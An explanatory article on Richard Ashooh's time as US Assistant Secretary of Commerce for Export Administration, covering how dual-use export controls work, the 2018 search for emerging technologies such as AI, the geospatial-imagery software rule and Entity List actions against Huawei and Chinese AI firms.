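# Richard Ashooh on export controls for AI and emerging technologies

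## Who is Richard Ashooh, and what did the job at Commerce involve?

Richard Ashooh is an American executive and former official who served as US Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration from August 2017 to July 2020. He was responsible for export controls on dual-use items, which are goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. Sellers must get a government licence before sending a controlled item abroad, and the government may refuse. In 2018, Congress gave these controls a permanent legal basis and ordered a search for emerging technologies to add to them, with artificial intelligence (AI) among the candidates. Ashooh later joined Lam Research, which makes chip-production equipment and sells it under the same rules, and he has also testified to Congress while working there.

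### From Senate staff to the Commerce Department

Ashooh comes from Manchester, New Hampshire, and started out on the staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs. According to the official biography in ProPublica's *Richard "Rich" Ashooh*, he focused mainly on federal procurement. He told senators in 2017 that he had worked there on technology transfer to adversary nations, "both illicit and inadvertent". Both accounts can be true, but technology transfer was probably only part of the work.

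Ashooh then spent more than two decades in the defence industry, at Lockheed's electronics group and then at BAE Systems, which bought it. The group specialised in electronic warfare, and the same biography says it grew from $800 million to nearly $5 billion over those years. Ashooh ran for Congress in 2010 and narrowly lost the Republican primary, as Gillis noted in *Ashooh nominated to BIS assistant secretary post*. Ashooh left BAE in 2015, ran a policy centre at the University of New Hampshire's law school, and then handled economic partnerships for the state's university system.

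President Trump nominated Ashooh in May 2017 to succeed Kevin Wolf, who had held the post under President Obama. The Senate confirmed the nomination in August, and Ashooh started on August 14. The job was at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US controls on dual-use exports and issues the export licenses. An under secretary, at first Mira Ricardel, ran the bureau, while Ashooh managed export control policy and represented Commerce on the committee that screens foreign investment.

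According to a later biography from the legal-education provider PLI, Ashooh led Commerce's work on the 2018 export control law and helped negotiate the investment-screening law that Congress passed alongside it. Such biographies tend to be generous, and many other people worked on both laws. The testimony from 2017 and 2018 is better evidence of what Ashooh argued for.

### How a dual-use control works

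BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which contain the Commerce Control List (CCL). The list describes controlled items by technical parameters and gives each entry a classification number, or ECCN.

In September 2017, Ashooh's second month in office, a federal court in Washington sentenced a Portuguese citizen, Joao Pereira da Fonseca, to 20 months in prison for conspiring to export goods to Iran without licences. The goods included precision lens equipment from a New Hampshire company. WTTL's *New BIS Leaders Hit Ground Walking, Not Running* (2017), an issue of a Washington trade newsletter, gave the equipment's classification as ECCN 2B001, controlled for national security and anti-terrorism reasons. The 2 stands for materials processing, the B for test, inspection and production equipment, and the last three digits identify the entry. A test table for inertial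 guidance systems, part of the same conspiracy, fell under 2B120, an entry that exists because of missile technology.

The manufacturer normally classifies the machine first, by comparing its performance with the figures in the entry. The entry may not cover a machine that falls just short of those figures, so it matters a great deal where the agencies set them. In his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Richard E. Ashooh* (2018), Ashooh called these choices national security determinations, in which the agencies decide when an item becomes useful enough to a military to warrant control.

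Next the exporter looks at the destination. The EAR sorts countries from close allies to embargoed states, and a machine that needs no licence for one country may need one for another. The exporter also has to check who the buyer is and how they will use the machine. If any of these checks shows that a licence is required, the exporter applies to BIS, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State also review the application. Hard cases can go to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, a multi-agency body that Ashooh chaired. The three other departments also clear every change to the EAR, so a rule that BIS issued in these years is weak evidence of what Ashooh personally wanted.

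Products that match no entry on the CCL are called EAR99. They are still subject to the EAR, but the exporter needs a licence only in special circumstances, such as a sale to a sanctioned country or party, or a use connected with weapons of mass destruction.

The EAR also treats it as an export when a company in the United States passes controlled technology to a foreign national, even if nothing leaves the country. Officials call this a "deemed export". According to WTTL, the Oregon chipmaker Lattice Semiconductor agreed in 2004 to pay $560,000 to settle BIS charges over unlicensed exports to China, and five of the charges concerned the training of Chinese nationals inside the United States.

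The controls described so far apply to items. BIS can also restrict exports to particular buyers, chiefly through the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which specified exports need a licence. The effectiveness of an item control depends on a technical description that lets an engineer tell whether a given product is covered. A buyer control needs little more than a name, but it does nothing to stop unlisted buyers or a listed company that purchases through a front.

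The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now mixes the two freely. Its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers advanced chips, and one of its tests is whether an overseas data centre remotely supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a group of countries of concern. The rule also requires a licence for shipments to Malaysia and four other countries, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they meet reporting conditions. Whether a chip needs a licence may therefore differ between two buildings in the same Malaysian city, depending on who owns the company renting each one.

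Many entries on the CCL come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a multilateral regime whose member states agree on lists of conventional arms and dual-use items to control. Each state then applies the lists through its own law. Three other regimes cover nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological items.

### The confirmation hearing

The Senate Banking Committee heard six nominees together on 18 July 2017. Its *Nomination Hearing* (2017) lists three for the housing department, two for Commerce and one for the Treasury. Ashooh's *Opening Statement before the Senate Banking Committee* began with the Pine Tree Riot, a protest in colonial New Hampshire. The British Crown had reserved the colony's tallest pines for Royal Navy masts, and colonists who wanted to sell the timber rebelled. Ashooh called the pines "the turbofan engines of their day", vital to both the navy and civilian trade, and described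 the Crown's policy as "in effect an export control" that had not worked out well for the King.

The analogy is loose because the Crown was securing supplies for its own fleet, which is closer to requisitioning than to keeping a technology from a rival. It does fit in one respect, which is that the policy put the burden on private producers, who stopped complying. Ashooh concluded only that weighing the security side of technology trade is older than the United States, not that controls are a mistake.

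Ashooh told the senators that the commercial sector now drives areas of technology that the national security establishment once led. He said responsibility for the resulting vulnerabilities rested "squarely" with BIS, which also had to encourage a robust technology trade. If that is right, the regulator's position has changed a good deal. It could ask the military about technologies the military had paid for, but it has to learn about commercial technologies from the companies that sell them, and those companies lose sales when controls take effect.

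Accounts of the day give little indication of how hard the senators pressed Ashooh on any of this. NLIHC's *Democratic Senators Challenge HUD Nominees During Hearing* (2017) records six Democrats, including Elizabeth Warren and Sherrod Brown, doubting that the housing nominees would stand up for affordable housing programmes. NLIHC is a housing organisation, so it had little reason to report exchanges about export licences. The committee approved all six nominees on 27 July, as Gallo reported in *Senate Banking Committee Approves Administration's HUD Nominees* (2017).

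Ashooh made his first remarks in office on 12 September, when he and Ricardel met one of the bureau's technical advisory committees, which are panels of outside experts. Members complained about Wassenaar controls on intrusion software, the parameters for high-performance computers, and encryption paperwork. WTTL found both officials vague about their priorities, but Ashooh did say that BIS had been "very reactive" to events abroad and wanted to get ahead of them.

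### The January 2018 testimony on foreign investment

The day after that meeting, President Trump stopped a Chinese-backed fund, Canyon Bridge, from buying Lattice, the chipmaker that had paid the deemed-export fine in 2004. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) had spent eight months on the deal and recommended blocking it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2018) describes an interagency body with nine Cabinet members that helps the President oversee the security side of foreign investment. CFIUS was concerned with who would own Lattice, whereas BIS had penalised the company for letting particular technology reach China.

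Congress wanted to remove limits on CFIUS. The committee could review only deals that gave a foreigner control of a US business, and filing was voluntary. A bill called FIRRMA would let the committee also review some smaller stakes, some joint ventures and land deals near military bases. Ashooh testified for the bill on 25 January 2018, beside Heath Tarbert of the Treasury and Eric Chewning of the Defense Department. He had reviewed almost 100 CFIUS cases since the previous August and had earlier worked for a defence company whose foreign takeover CFIUS had examined.

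Ashooh supported the bill but objected to one of its thresholds. The bill would require investors owned by foreign states to file with CFIUS when they acquired 25 percent or more of a US business. Ashooh thought that figure too high because investors could easily structure a deal to evade it. For example, a state-owned fund could avoid filing by buying 24 percent, which can still be enough to influence a small technology company. Ashooh asked for a lower threshold without naming one.

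Lowering the threshold, as requested, would add to CFIUS's growing caseload. According to Tarbert's figures in Covington's *White House Support for CFIUS Reform and Affirmation of U.S. Open Investment* (2018), cases rose from fewer than 100 a year in 2009 and 2010 to nearly 240 in 2017. About 70 percent of the 2017 cases went to a second-stage investigation, compared with 4 percent in 2007. Ashooh also warned against any signal that the United States no longer welcomed foreign investment, and agreed with Senator Thom Tillis that wider review powers might discourage it. He saw a solution in the bill's timing, which delayed the new powers until CFIUS had the regulations and resources to use them.

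Much of the written testimony dealt with the boundary between CFIUS and export controls. Ashooh said that CFIUS reviews individual transactions for the risks of foreign ownership, while export controls cover a specific technology however it is transferred and can keep it from almost any foreign national anywhere in the United States. Blocking one purchase doesn't stop another company from selling the same know-how, but an export control on that know-how applies to both companies. Ashooh therefore wanted the two systems to complement each other, and warned that overlap could overburden CFIUS and partly duplicate the "more comprehensive" coverage of export controls. As a Commerce official, he was also defending his department's territory, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

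The boundary mattered most for joint ventures. A US company can contribute technology and staff support to an overseas venture without selling any part of itself, so CFIUS had nothing to review. At a House Financial Services Committee hearing in March (*Evaluating CFIUS*, 2018), Tarbert called some of these ventures acquisitions by another name, because the foreign partner ends up able to replicate the American business. Robert Pittenger, the bill's sponsor in the House, insisted that export controls alone could not protect the country from harmful investment. "We cannot do it with one authority alone," Ashooh told him, but he maintained that each authority should stick to what it was designed for.

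The argument for export controls is weakest for technologies that nobody has yet put on the CCL. In January, Ashooh said BIS already had the tools to find them. He argued that the export control system had coped with innovation for decades, that the EAR were flexible, and that the technical advisory committees kept the bureau in touch with industry. Senator Warren was doubtful. The Defense Department had failed to update its own list of militarily critical technologies, and she asked whether the whole process was systematic enough to keep up. Ashooh pointed again to the advisory committees, which Covington described as working on an ad hoc basis.

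In March Ashooh told the House that BIS constantly reviews the CCL and removes items that no longer matter, such as vacuum tubes. He said BIS relies on private-sector experts because new technology comes from the private sector, and that it tries to keep controls narrow so that everything else can be traded freely.

This defence is strong on legal power but weaker on method. BIS could add a technology to the CCL once it knew what to write there. But Ashooh himself defined emerging technologies as ones that "may not yet be well understood", and a list built on technical parameters requires someone to understand them first. The January testimony partly acknowledges this problem by committing BIS to making its work on emerging technologies "systematic, proactive, and institutionalized", and it mentions a review already under way to use the bureau's powers better. Congress went further that summer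 and made identifying such technologies a legal duty under Section 1758 of its new export control law.

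## How did the 2018 rulemaking try to decide which AI to control?

President Trump signed the new law, the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), in August 2018 together with FIRRMA. Section 1758 of ECRA came out of a bargain over the two bills. An early draft of FIRRMA would have let CFIUS review transfers of intellectual property out of the country, according to *Defining “Emerging Technologies”* by Lichtenbaum, Ban and Johnson. Representative Michael McCaul says in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul on BIS Decision to Change Terminology, Dodge Statutory Responsibility* that Congress dropped CFIUS's proposed power over outbound joint ventures and, in exchange, required BIS to identify and control emerging and foundational technologies. Ashooh had wanted CFIUS and export controls to keep separate roles, and under the final laws they mostly did.

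### How Section 1758 works

The President must direct the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, and other relevant agencies, to search continuously for technologies that are essential to national security and that the main control lists do not yet cover. The agencies can use classified information, material from CFIUS cases and advice from the Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee, whose members come from industry, universities and government.

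Congress did not define "emerging" or "foundational" technologies. Foundational technologies are roughly the older ones. Hanke (2021), in *David Hanke Testimony*, described them as mature, well-understood technologies that the export control system had already downgraded, but in which US companies still held know-how that mattered to national security.

The agencies must weigh three factors: how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and how well a control would limit its spread abroad. A machine-learning method that Chinese laboratories already use would therefore be a poor candidate for control, no matter how valuable it might be to an army.

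Once the agencies have identified a technology, BIS sets the level of control after considering likely uses, users and destinations. At a minimum, it must require a licence for exports to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. China is under a US arms embargo, so exporting any identified technology there requires a licence.

The State Department must propose the control to the relevant multilateral regime in the following year, according to *Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof, 2021), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The technology also becomes a "critical technology" for CFIUS, so some foreign investors must file before buying into a company that works on it.

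### Ashooh's September 2018 testimony

On 6 September 2018, a little over three weeks after the signing, Ashooh appeared before the Senate subcommittee that handles the Commerce Department's budget. In *Statement of Richard Ashooh* (2018), he told the senators that the US export control system was "uniquely designed to identify and classify emerging technologies" and that the new authority added to powers BIS already had. He had expressed much the same confidence in January.

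Most of the statement was about workload. BIS had processed 34,142 export licence applications in fiscal 2017, or more than 90 a day, along with 4,993 requests to classify products. Its CFIUS analysts were handling 30 cases each, up from about 17 at the start of the decade. BIS was also helping to decide which products to exempt from the President's steel and aluminium tariffs, and had 25,045 active steel cases. Ashooh said BIS was re-examining its personnel needs because of ECRA. The budget request included four more people for CFIUS work, but BIS had based that number on the caseload before FIRRMA.

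Ashooh's statement gave no timetable for the search or example of a technology that BIS might control. That is understandable three weeks in, but the staffing problem lasted. In July 2019 Eric Hirschhorn, a former head of BIS, told senators that the bureau was "one deep". If the engineer who reviews machine tools broke a leg, he said, BIS could not ask the chemist down the hall to take over. He put the budget at around $114 million and the need at $130 million or more, according to the hearing record, the Senate Banking Committee's *Export Control Reform Implementation* (2020).

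### The November 2018 notice

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened the public part of the search on 19 November 2018 with its *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*. This was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking (ANPRM), which an agency publishes to collect comments before it proposes any rule, so it imposed no controls. Matthew Borman, Ashooh's deputy, signed it, but his signature is little evidence of how much Ashooh shaped the text, and some commenters addressed their replies to Ashooh.

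The notice has 14 categories: biotechnology; AI and machine learning; positioning, navigation and timing; microprocessors; advanced computing; data analytics; quantum information and sensing; logistics; additive manufacturing (3D printing); robotics; brain-computer interfaces; hypersonics; advanced materials; and advanced surveillance. Under AI there are 11 subheadings:

- neural networks and deep learning
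- evolution and genetic computation
- reinforcement learning
- computer vision
- expert systems
- speech and audio processing
- natural language processing
- planning
- audio and video manipulation, such as voice cloning and deepfakes
- AI cloud technologies
- AI chipsets

These entries are different kinds of things. Reinforcement learning is a way of training a system, natural language processing is a family of tasks, and a chipset is a physical object that a customs officer can find in a shipment. BIS gave scheduling and game playing as examples of "planning", so that entry could cover a chess program or software that schedules airline crews. None of the entries has a performance figure like those on the CCL.

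BIS called the categories representative, meaning that the agencies would look within them for specific technologies, and did not intend them as draft controls. Daly (2019), a former Treasury official, told the Senate that BIS had later explained that any control would reach only a narrow subset. Companies still worried. The law firm Akin Gump's note *BIS Publishes New 0Y521 Control on Certain Machine Learning* partly blamed BIS for listing broad categories without describing the threat that existing controls had missed. At the time, technology in these categories needed a licence only for embargoed countries, state supporters of terrorism, and restricted uses or users, so an ordinary Chinese company could buy most of it without one.

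BIS asked the public seven questions. The first four were how to define an emerging technology, what criteria to apply, which sources to consult and which other categories to review. BIS also asked how far each technology had developed at home and abroad, how controls would affect US leadership, and whether there were other approaches, including how mature a technology should be before anyone considers controlling it. The first two questions are in some tension with Ashooh's claim, ten weeks earlier, that the system was uniquely designed for this work. But ECRA required BIS to consult the public, and BIS may already have had criteria when it asked for them.

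BIS also ruled out extending its controls to "fundamental research", broadly meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. A university group that posts a new training method online would stay outside the rules. A company's unpublished code would not have the same protection, though in AI the two kinds of work are hard to separate because company researchers publish so much.

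The public originally had 30 days to comment. Several industries asked for more time, according to USCIB's *Business Calls for More Time on Proposed Tech Export Controls*, and the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the deadline from 19 December 2018 to 10 January 2019.

### What companies and researchers answered

BIS received 246 responses, by Rafaelof's count. Many companies thought the categories were too old or too broad to be useful. According to the survey by Lichtenbaum and colleagues, Amazon wrote that five of them, including AI and machine learning, were "not emerging" but "ubiquitous" after decades of development. Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, wrote to Ashooh that AI was a "general purpose" technology with uses in nearly every part of the economy. It asked for narrow controls that allies would share.

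An earlier case supports Business Roundtable's request. In 2002 Congress's audit office found US policy on exporting chip technology to China "unclear and inconsistent", because the regulations did not specify what level of technology companies could sell. Other Wassenaar members did not enforce similar controls. China still got the equipment, and US manufacturers lost market share to Japanese ones. If this account is right, a vague control can fail even when allies belong to the same regime.

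Other companies worried about their staff. Facebook described AI research as "inherently international", and Google asked for an exemption from the deemed-export rule, citing barriers to recruiting and keeping top talent. Microsoft suggested tying any control to particular uses or users so ordinary collaboration could continue. These companies had commercial reasons to object, so the replies from researchers are more informative about whether controls on AI could work.

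Responding for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), its director, Jason Matheny, advised against general controls on AI software in *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (Matheny, 2019). He argued that software is easy to steal and hard to define in law, and that the ambiguity would lead careful researchers to share too little and reckless ones to exploit it. He also noted that many researchers share code and data even where the legal definition of fundamental research does not protect them. He made exceptions for products such as surveillance and censorship tools.

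More surprisingly, Matheny also opposed controls on AI chips, arguing that China would replace US chips with its own. His example was the Sunway TaihuLight, a supercomputer that China built with a locally designed chip after US controls cut off Intel's processors. It was the world's fastest for two years. But one state-backed machine is thin evidence that China could replace AI chips in commercial volumes.

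Matheny preferred to control the equipment that makes the chips. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands supplied about 94 percent of it, a set of the latest lithography equipment cost $120 million, and such tools are too large and fragile to smuggle easily. Ben Buchanan, also of CSET, took a similar view at the July 2019 hearing. He divided machine learning into data, algorithms and computing power, and thought export controls suited computing power because computers are physical objects. He also stressed that allies would have to take part. Because Matheny and Buchanan worked at the same centre, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

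Evans, who had studied dual-use controls for over a decade, focused on timing in *Advice to the US Dept of Commerce* (2019). Evans estimated that it could take up to four years after identifying a technology to get other countries to control it. BIS should therefore control only technologies that the United States could be sure it would have, and other countries would lack, for that long. Probably very little AI software met that standard in 2019.

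Evans also noticed that Section 1758 requires BIS to control any technology the agencies identify, which leaves no obvious place for technologies that are worrying but unsuitable for export controls. Evans wanted an earlier stage at which the agencies could choose other tools, and expiry dates on any controls they adopted.

### What BIS did with the answers

At the bureau's annual conference in July 2019, officials said their AI review had three parts, according to Pillsbury's *Update on U.S. Government Review of "Emerging and Foundational" Technologies*. They were checking whether existing controls still covered new processors, looking for AI technologies that nobody controlled, and identifying very specialised applications. They promised a proposed rule in "weeks, not months".

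In December 2019, Borman said in Brussels that he expected six proposed rules early in 2020, covering AI, quantum technology, semiconductor design, chemicals, biotechnology and possibly 3D printing. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS to Propose First Set of Emerging Tech Controls in Six Areas* (2019) attributed the delay in issuing them to a long interagency review, among other things. Borman said the agencies had set up working groups and "optimistically called them 'sprint groups'".

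In the meantime, BIS could still send an exporter a letter requiring a licence for a single transaction, even if the product was not on any list. Borman said BIS had recently done this for a "very advanced" AI export to a country of concern, but he did not name the country or the product. BIS could therefore restrict an AI export without an AI entry on the CCL, but only if officials heard about the sale in time.

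BIS issued four rules that it later counted as controls on emerging technologies:

| Date | What BIS controlled | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2019 | Five items, including microwave transistors, post-quantum cryptography and hydrophones | Wassenaar, 2018 meeting |
| 6 January 2020 | AI software for analysing geospatial imagery | US control, temporary |
| 17 June 2020 | 24 items related to chemical and biological weapons | Multilateral consultations |
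| 5 October 2020 | Further dual-use items | Wassenaar, 2019 meeting |

The last of them, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain New Controls on Emerging Technologies Agreed at Wassenaar Arrangement* (2020), came after Ashooh had left. The first was not based on the public comments. Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Imposes Controls on Five Types of ‘Emerging Technologies’* (2019) lists five items that allies had already agreed to control in 2018, before the comment period closed. The United States also proposes items to Wassenaar, so American officials may have initiated some of these controls, but the controls did not come from the new search. Only the January 2020 rule was about AI.

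The work on foundational technologies went more slowly. Borman had hoped to publish a notice in early January 2020, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Identification and Review of Controls for Certain Foundational Technologies* (2020) appeared on 27 August, the month after Ashooh left. Borman signed this notice too. It had no list of categories but mentioned chip-making equipment, lasers, sensors and underwater systems as possible examples. BIS again asked for help with the definition and received 54 comments.

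In 2022 BIS proposed to stop sorting technologies into "emerging" and "foundational" and call them all "Section 1758 technologies". It hoped to save agencies the time they spent on the distinction, according to Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Department Plan to Nix “Emerging” and “Foundational” Technologies Distinction*. The change made administrative sense, since the law prescribes the same minimum control for both. McCaul called it a "blatant attempt" to avoid the duty and pointed out that BIS had identified no foundational technologies in four years. BIS has continued looking for technologies to control under the new name. In June 2026 it sent the White House an interim final rule on "Critical Technologies Controls" based on Section 1758, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026).

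### Was BIS too slow?

Senators from both parties complained about the delay while Ashooh was still in office. In November 2019 Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, asked Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross why the Treasury had already published draft rules for FIRRMA while Commerce lagged. In their letter (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Schumer Urge Commerce Department to Implement Export Controls*, 2019), they acknowledged the technical difficulties and the shortage of staff, but gave no example of an AI technology that China had obtained because of the delay. In June 2021, after Ashooh had left, ten Republican senators urged Ross's successor to work faster, as Shepardson (2021) reported.

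Rafaelof made the most detailed case that same month, concluding that Commerce had "failed to carry out its responsibilities". The advisory committee on emerging technology first met under its new mandate in May 2020, almost two years after BIS announced the change. The assistant secretary for export administration (Ashooh until July 2020) could have commissioned special reports from the committee but had not. Rafaelof also argued that the missing list weakened CFIUS. US AI start-ups received just over $17 billion in foreign investment in 2019 and 2020, and a clear definition would probably have forced some of those investors to file.

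The damage to CFIUS was probably smaller than this suggests. Trade lawyers told Export Compliance Daily (2021) that the committee was still catching unreported deals in critical technology, especially in semiconductors. Rafaelof's own paper gives an example from May 2020, when CFIUS stopped Ekso Bionics, a Californian maker of robotic exoskeletons, from entering a joint venture with Chinese investors. By contrast, BIS may never learn of an export if the technology is not on the CCL and the buyer is not on a list.

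The administration sent no witness to the July 2019 hearing, and Senator Jon Tester complained about it. The fullest defence of BIS's approach came in September 2021 from Jeremy Pelter, then acting head of BIS. Pelter (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Jeremy Pelter*, counted 37 emerging technologies that BIS had added to the CCL through the four rules. He argued that agencies struggle to define a technology while it is still partly theoretical, and that a control that only the United States applies sends buyers to foreign suppliers and deprives US companies of money for research.

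Pelter's evidence came from the satellite industry. In 1999 the United States began treating commercial satellites as munitions, while other countries kept them under milder dual-use rules. The US share of global satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 percent in 1996–98 to 41 percent in 2002–05. Other causes may have contributed, but the companies BIS surveyed reported losing sales because of the rules, and one said customers in allied countries saw it as "the supplier of last choice". Hirschhorn argued similarly in 2019 that if the United States alone controls a technology too tightly, the research is likely to move abroad.

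This is a strong argument against broad controls on AI, and BIS was probably right not to put neural networks on the CCL. But it is a much weaker excuse for the delay. BIS could have announced in 2019 which AI subheadings it had reviewed and decided to leave alone, without harming US research. Companies had asked for narrow rules but were left guessing. By November 2019 companies, trade groups and BIS's own officials were growing frustrated, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce 'Slow' to Propose Controls on Emerging Tech* (2019). The count of 37 technologies also doesn't address the complaint about AI, because only one of them was an AI technology.

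### Controls on AI since 2022

The United States has since controlled AI mainly through hardware. In October 2022 BIS restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, which followed Matheny's advice on equipment but went against it on chips. In December 2024 it extended licence requirements to some foreign-made chip tools, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, but BIS never enforced it and announced that May that it would rescind it. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models themselves, forcing Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's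 New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In November 2026 BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in the same document that restricted remote access to chips. The new rule gives data centres that already serve the targeted companies 90 days to obtain a licence, but exempts the recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use.

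## Which AI software and Chinese companies were restricted under Ashooh?

While Ashooh was in office, BIS added one kind of AI software to the CCL, programs that train neural networks to analyse geospatial imagery such as satellite photographs. Ashooh signed the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), on 17 December 2019, and it took effect on 6 January 2020. He also signed the rule by which BIS restricted sales to several Chinese AI companies by putting them on the Entity List. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross signed the best-known listing of the period, which covered the telecommunications company Huawei.

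### The rule on geospatial imagery software

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed the software in the 0Y521 series, a temporary classification for items that match no existing entry on the Commerce Control List (CCL) but that the agencies want to control at once. BIS's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2012) created the series and required a licence for every country except Canada. Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control* (2020) explains the code. The 0 is the CCL's miscellaneous category, the Y stands for a letter that gives the type of item, the 5 marks a control that only the United States applies, and the 21 comes from the number of a similar category on the State Department's munitions list. The letter for software is D, so this entry is 0D521.

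To use the series, Commerce needs the Defense and State Departments to agree that the item may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy reasons justify a control. The classification lasts one year. BIS can extend it twice, by a year each time, if the government has proposed the control to the relevant multilateral regime, which in this case was Wassenaar. After three years, the classification can continue only if the under secretary publishes a determination. Otherwise the item either gets a regular entry on the CCL or becomes EAR99. Without these limits, an urgent control could easily stay in force for years without support from allies.

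The rule covers software "specially designed" to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI model that learns from examples to recognise objects in images. The network's job must be to analyse geospatial imagery and point clouds, which are sets of points with coordinates, such as a laser scanner produces. A program falls under the rule only if it has all four of these features:

- It has a graphical interface in which the user picks out objects, such as vehicles or houses, to create positive and negative samples (pictures that show the object of interest and pictures that don't).
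- It adjusts the positive samples for scale, colour and rotation, so that they differ less from one another.
- It trains the network on both sets of samples to detect the object.
- It uses the trained network to find the object in geospatial imagery by matching "rotational patterns".

Suppose a company in Colorado sells a program that trains networks to find trucks in satellite images and point clouds. An analyst clicks on 200 trucks and on 200 sheds and boulders that look like trucks. The program resizes the truck pictures, evens out their colours and turns them to face the same way. It then trains a network on the samples, and the network searches new images by matching the trucks' rotational patterns. This program has all four features, so the company needs a licence to sell it even to a customer in Britain. BIS and the other agencies would consider the application case by case. The only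 exception is for exports by or to the US government.

If a competitor sold the same program without the graphical interface, the analyst would have to supply a file of samples labelled with another tool. The rule wouldn't cover this version because it lacks the first feature, though its network may find trucks just as well. The competitor could sell it to most foreign customers without a licence, unless another entry on the CCL applies. The rule's narrow description excludes a lot of ordinary software, but it also makes the rule fairly easy to avoid by changing a program's design.

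The words "specially designed" narrow the rule further. The law firm Paul Hastings pointed out that general AI software capable of training such networks falls outside the rule unless someone developed it for that purpose. Berkeley Lab told its staff in *Issuance of Export Control Regulations* that the rule also leaves out the know-how behind the software.

The deemed-export rule still applies to the program's source code, though Canadians are exempt. According to Akin Gump, a US employer would need a licence to release the code to a foreign engineer on a work visa, even if that engineer had written it.

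Some of the terms are also vague. The EAR do not define "geospatial", and Akin Gump asked whether it might include laser scans from cars or a phone video with location data. The firm also asked whether matching "rotational patterns" just means comparing pictures of an object from different angles. If so, the fourth feature may be common in image-recognition software. BIS invited comments until 6 March 2020, although the 0Y521 procedure did not require it to.

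BIS did not explain what threat had prompted the rule, but Ashooh's successor, Thea Kendler, gave some of the reasoning in January 2022. She said that this use of AI raised national security concerns and that BIS had found the United States to be the only developer of such software, according to WorldECR's *US Assistant Secretary for Export Administration pushes for plurilateralism* (2022). If so, this was one of the few AI products that the United States could usefully control alone, at least for a while. But the finding may hold only for the exact combination of four features. Akin Gump notes that agencies usually come across 0Y521 items when a company asks them to classify a product. The description in this rule is specific enough that it may have been based on a single product.

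The rule may therefore have had little connection to the search for emerging technologies that BIS began with its 2018 ANPRM. Akin Gump suspected that BIS chose the 0Y521 procedure because it allowed BIS to impose the control immediately, whereas Section 1758 would have required BIS to publish a proposal first. BIS later described the control as consistent with Section 1758.

### What happened to the control

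The United States proposed the control to Wassenaar within the first year, but the regime did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2021) therefore extended the control to 6 January 2022. Wassenaar held only limited discussions in 2021, and the bureau's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) extended the control for a second year, the last ordinarily allowed. Later that month, Kendler said the United States was still pursuing the proposal.

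The control appears to have lapsed on 6 January 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have had to publish any further extension, and none appears in its list of that year's rules, *Published 2023* (2023). In June 2026, BIS's table of 0Y521 items, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, still listed the software but gave January 2023 as the date when it would become EAR99. BIS doesn't seem to remove expired entries very often, since the table also lists an epoxy for hiding components from X-ray imaging, with an expiry date in 2016.

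The only AI software control of Ashooh's tenure probably lasted three years, and the United States applied it alone the whole time. The pandemic explains why Wassenaar members reached no agreement in the first two years, but it may not explain the third year.

### Huawei and the Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the list from 16 May 2019, mainly because a US indictment accused Huawei of violating sanctions on Iran and obstructing the government's work. The Bureau (BIS) included the affiliates because it expected Huawei to use them to get around the restrictions. Exporters now needed a licence to send these companies anything subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), including EAR99 products, and BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial.

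Ross signed the rule, but an interagency panel called the End-User Review Committee made the decision. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury. The committee can add a company to the list by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so a single department can block a removal.

BIS added 46 more Huawei affiliates in August 2019. It also issued a temporary general licence that allowed some dealings with Huawei to continue, and kept extending it into the summer of 2020. WilmerHale's *Commerce Department Escalates US-China Technology Competition, Targeting Huawei Again* (2020) says one purpose was to give telecommunications providers, especially in rural America, time to replace their Huawei equipment.

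### The October 2019 listings

Ashooh did sign the next major listing, on 7 October 2019. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) covered 28 Chinese organisations. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang, a region in western China, and the other eight were companies:

- Hikvision and Dahua, which make video surveillance equipment
- SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and iFLYTEK, which develop AI
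- Xiamen Meiya Pico and Yixin

Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Adds 28 Chinese Organizations to the Entity List* (2019) describes the group as specialists in AI and other technologies for surveillance.

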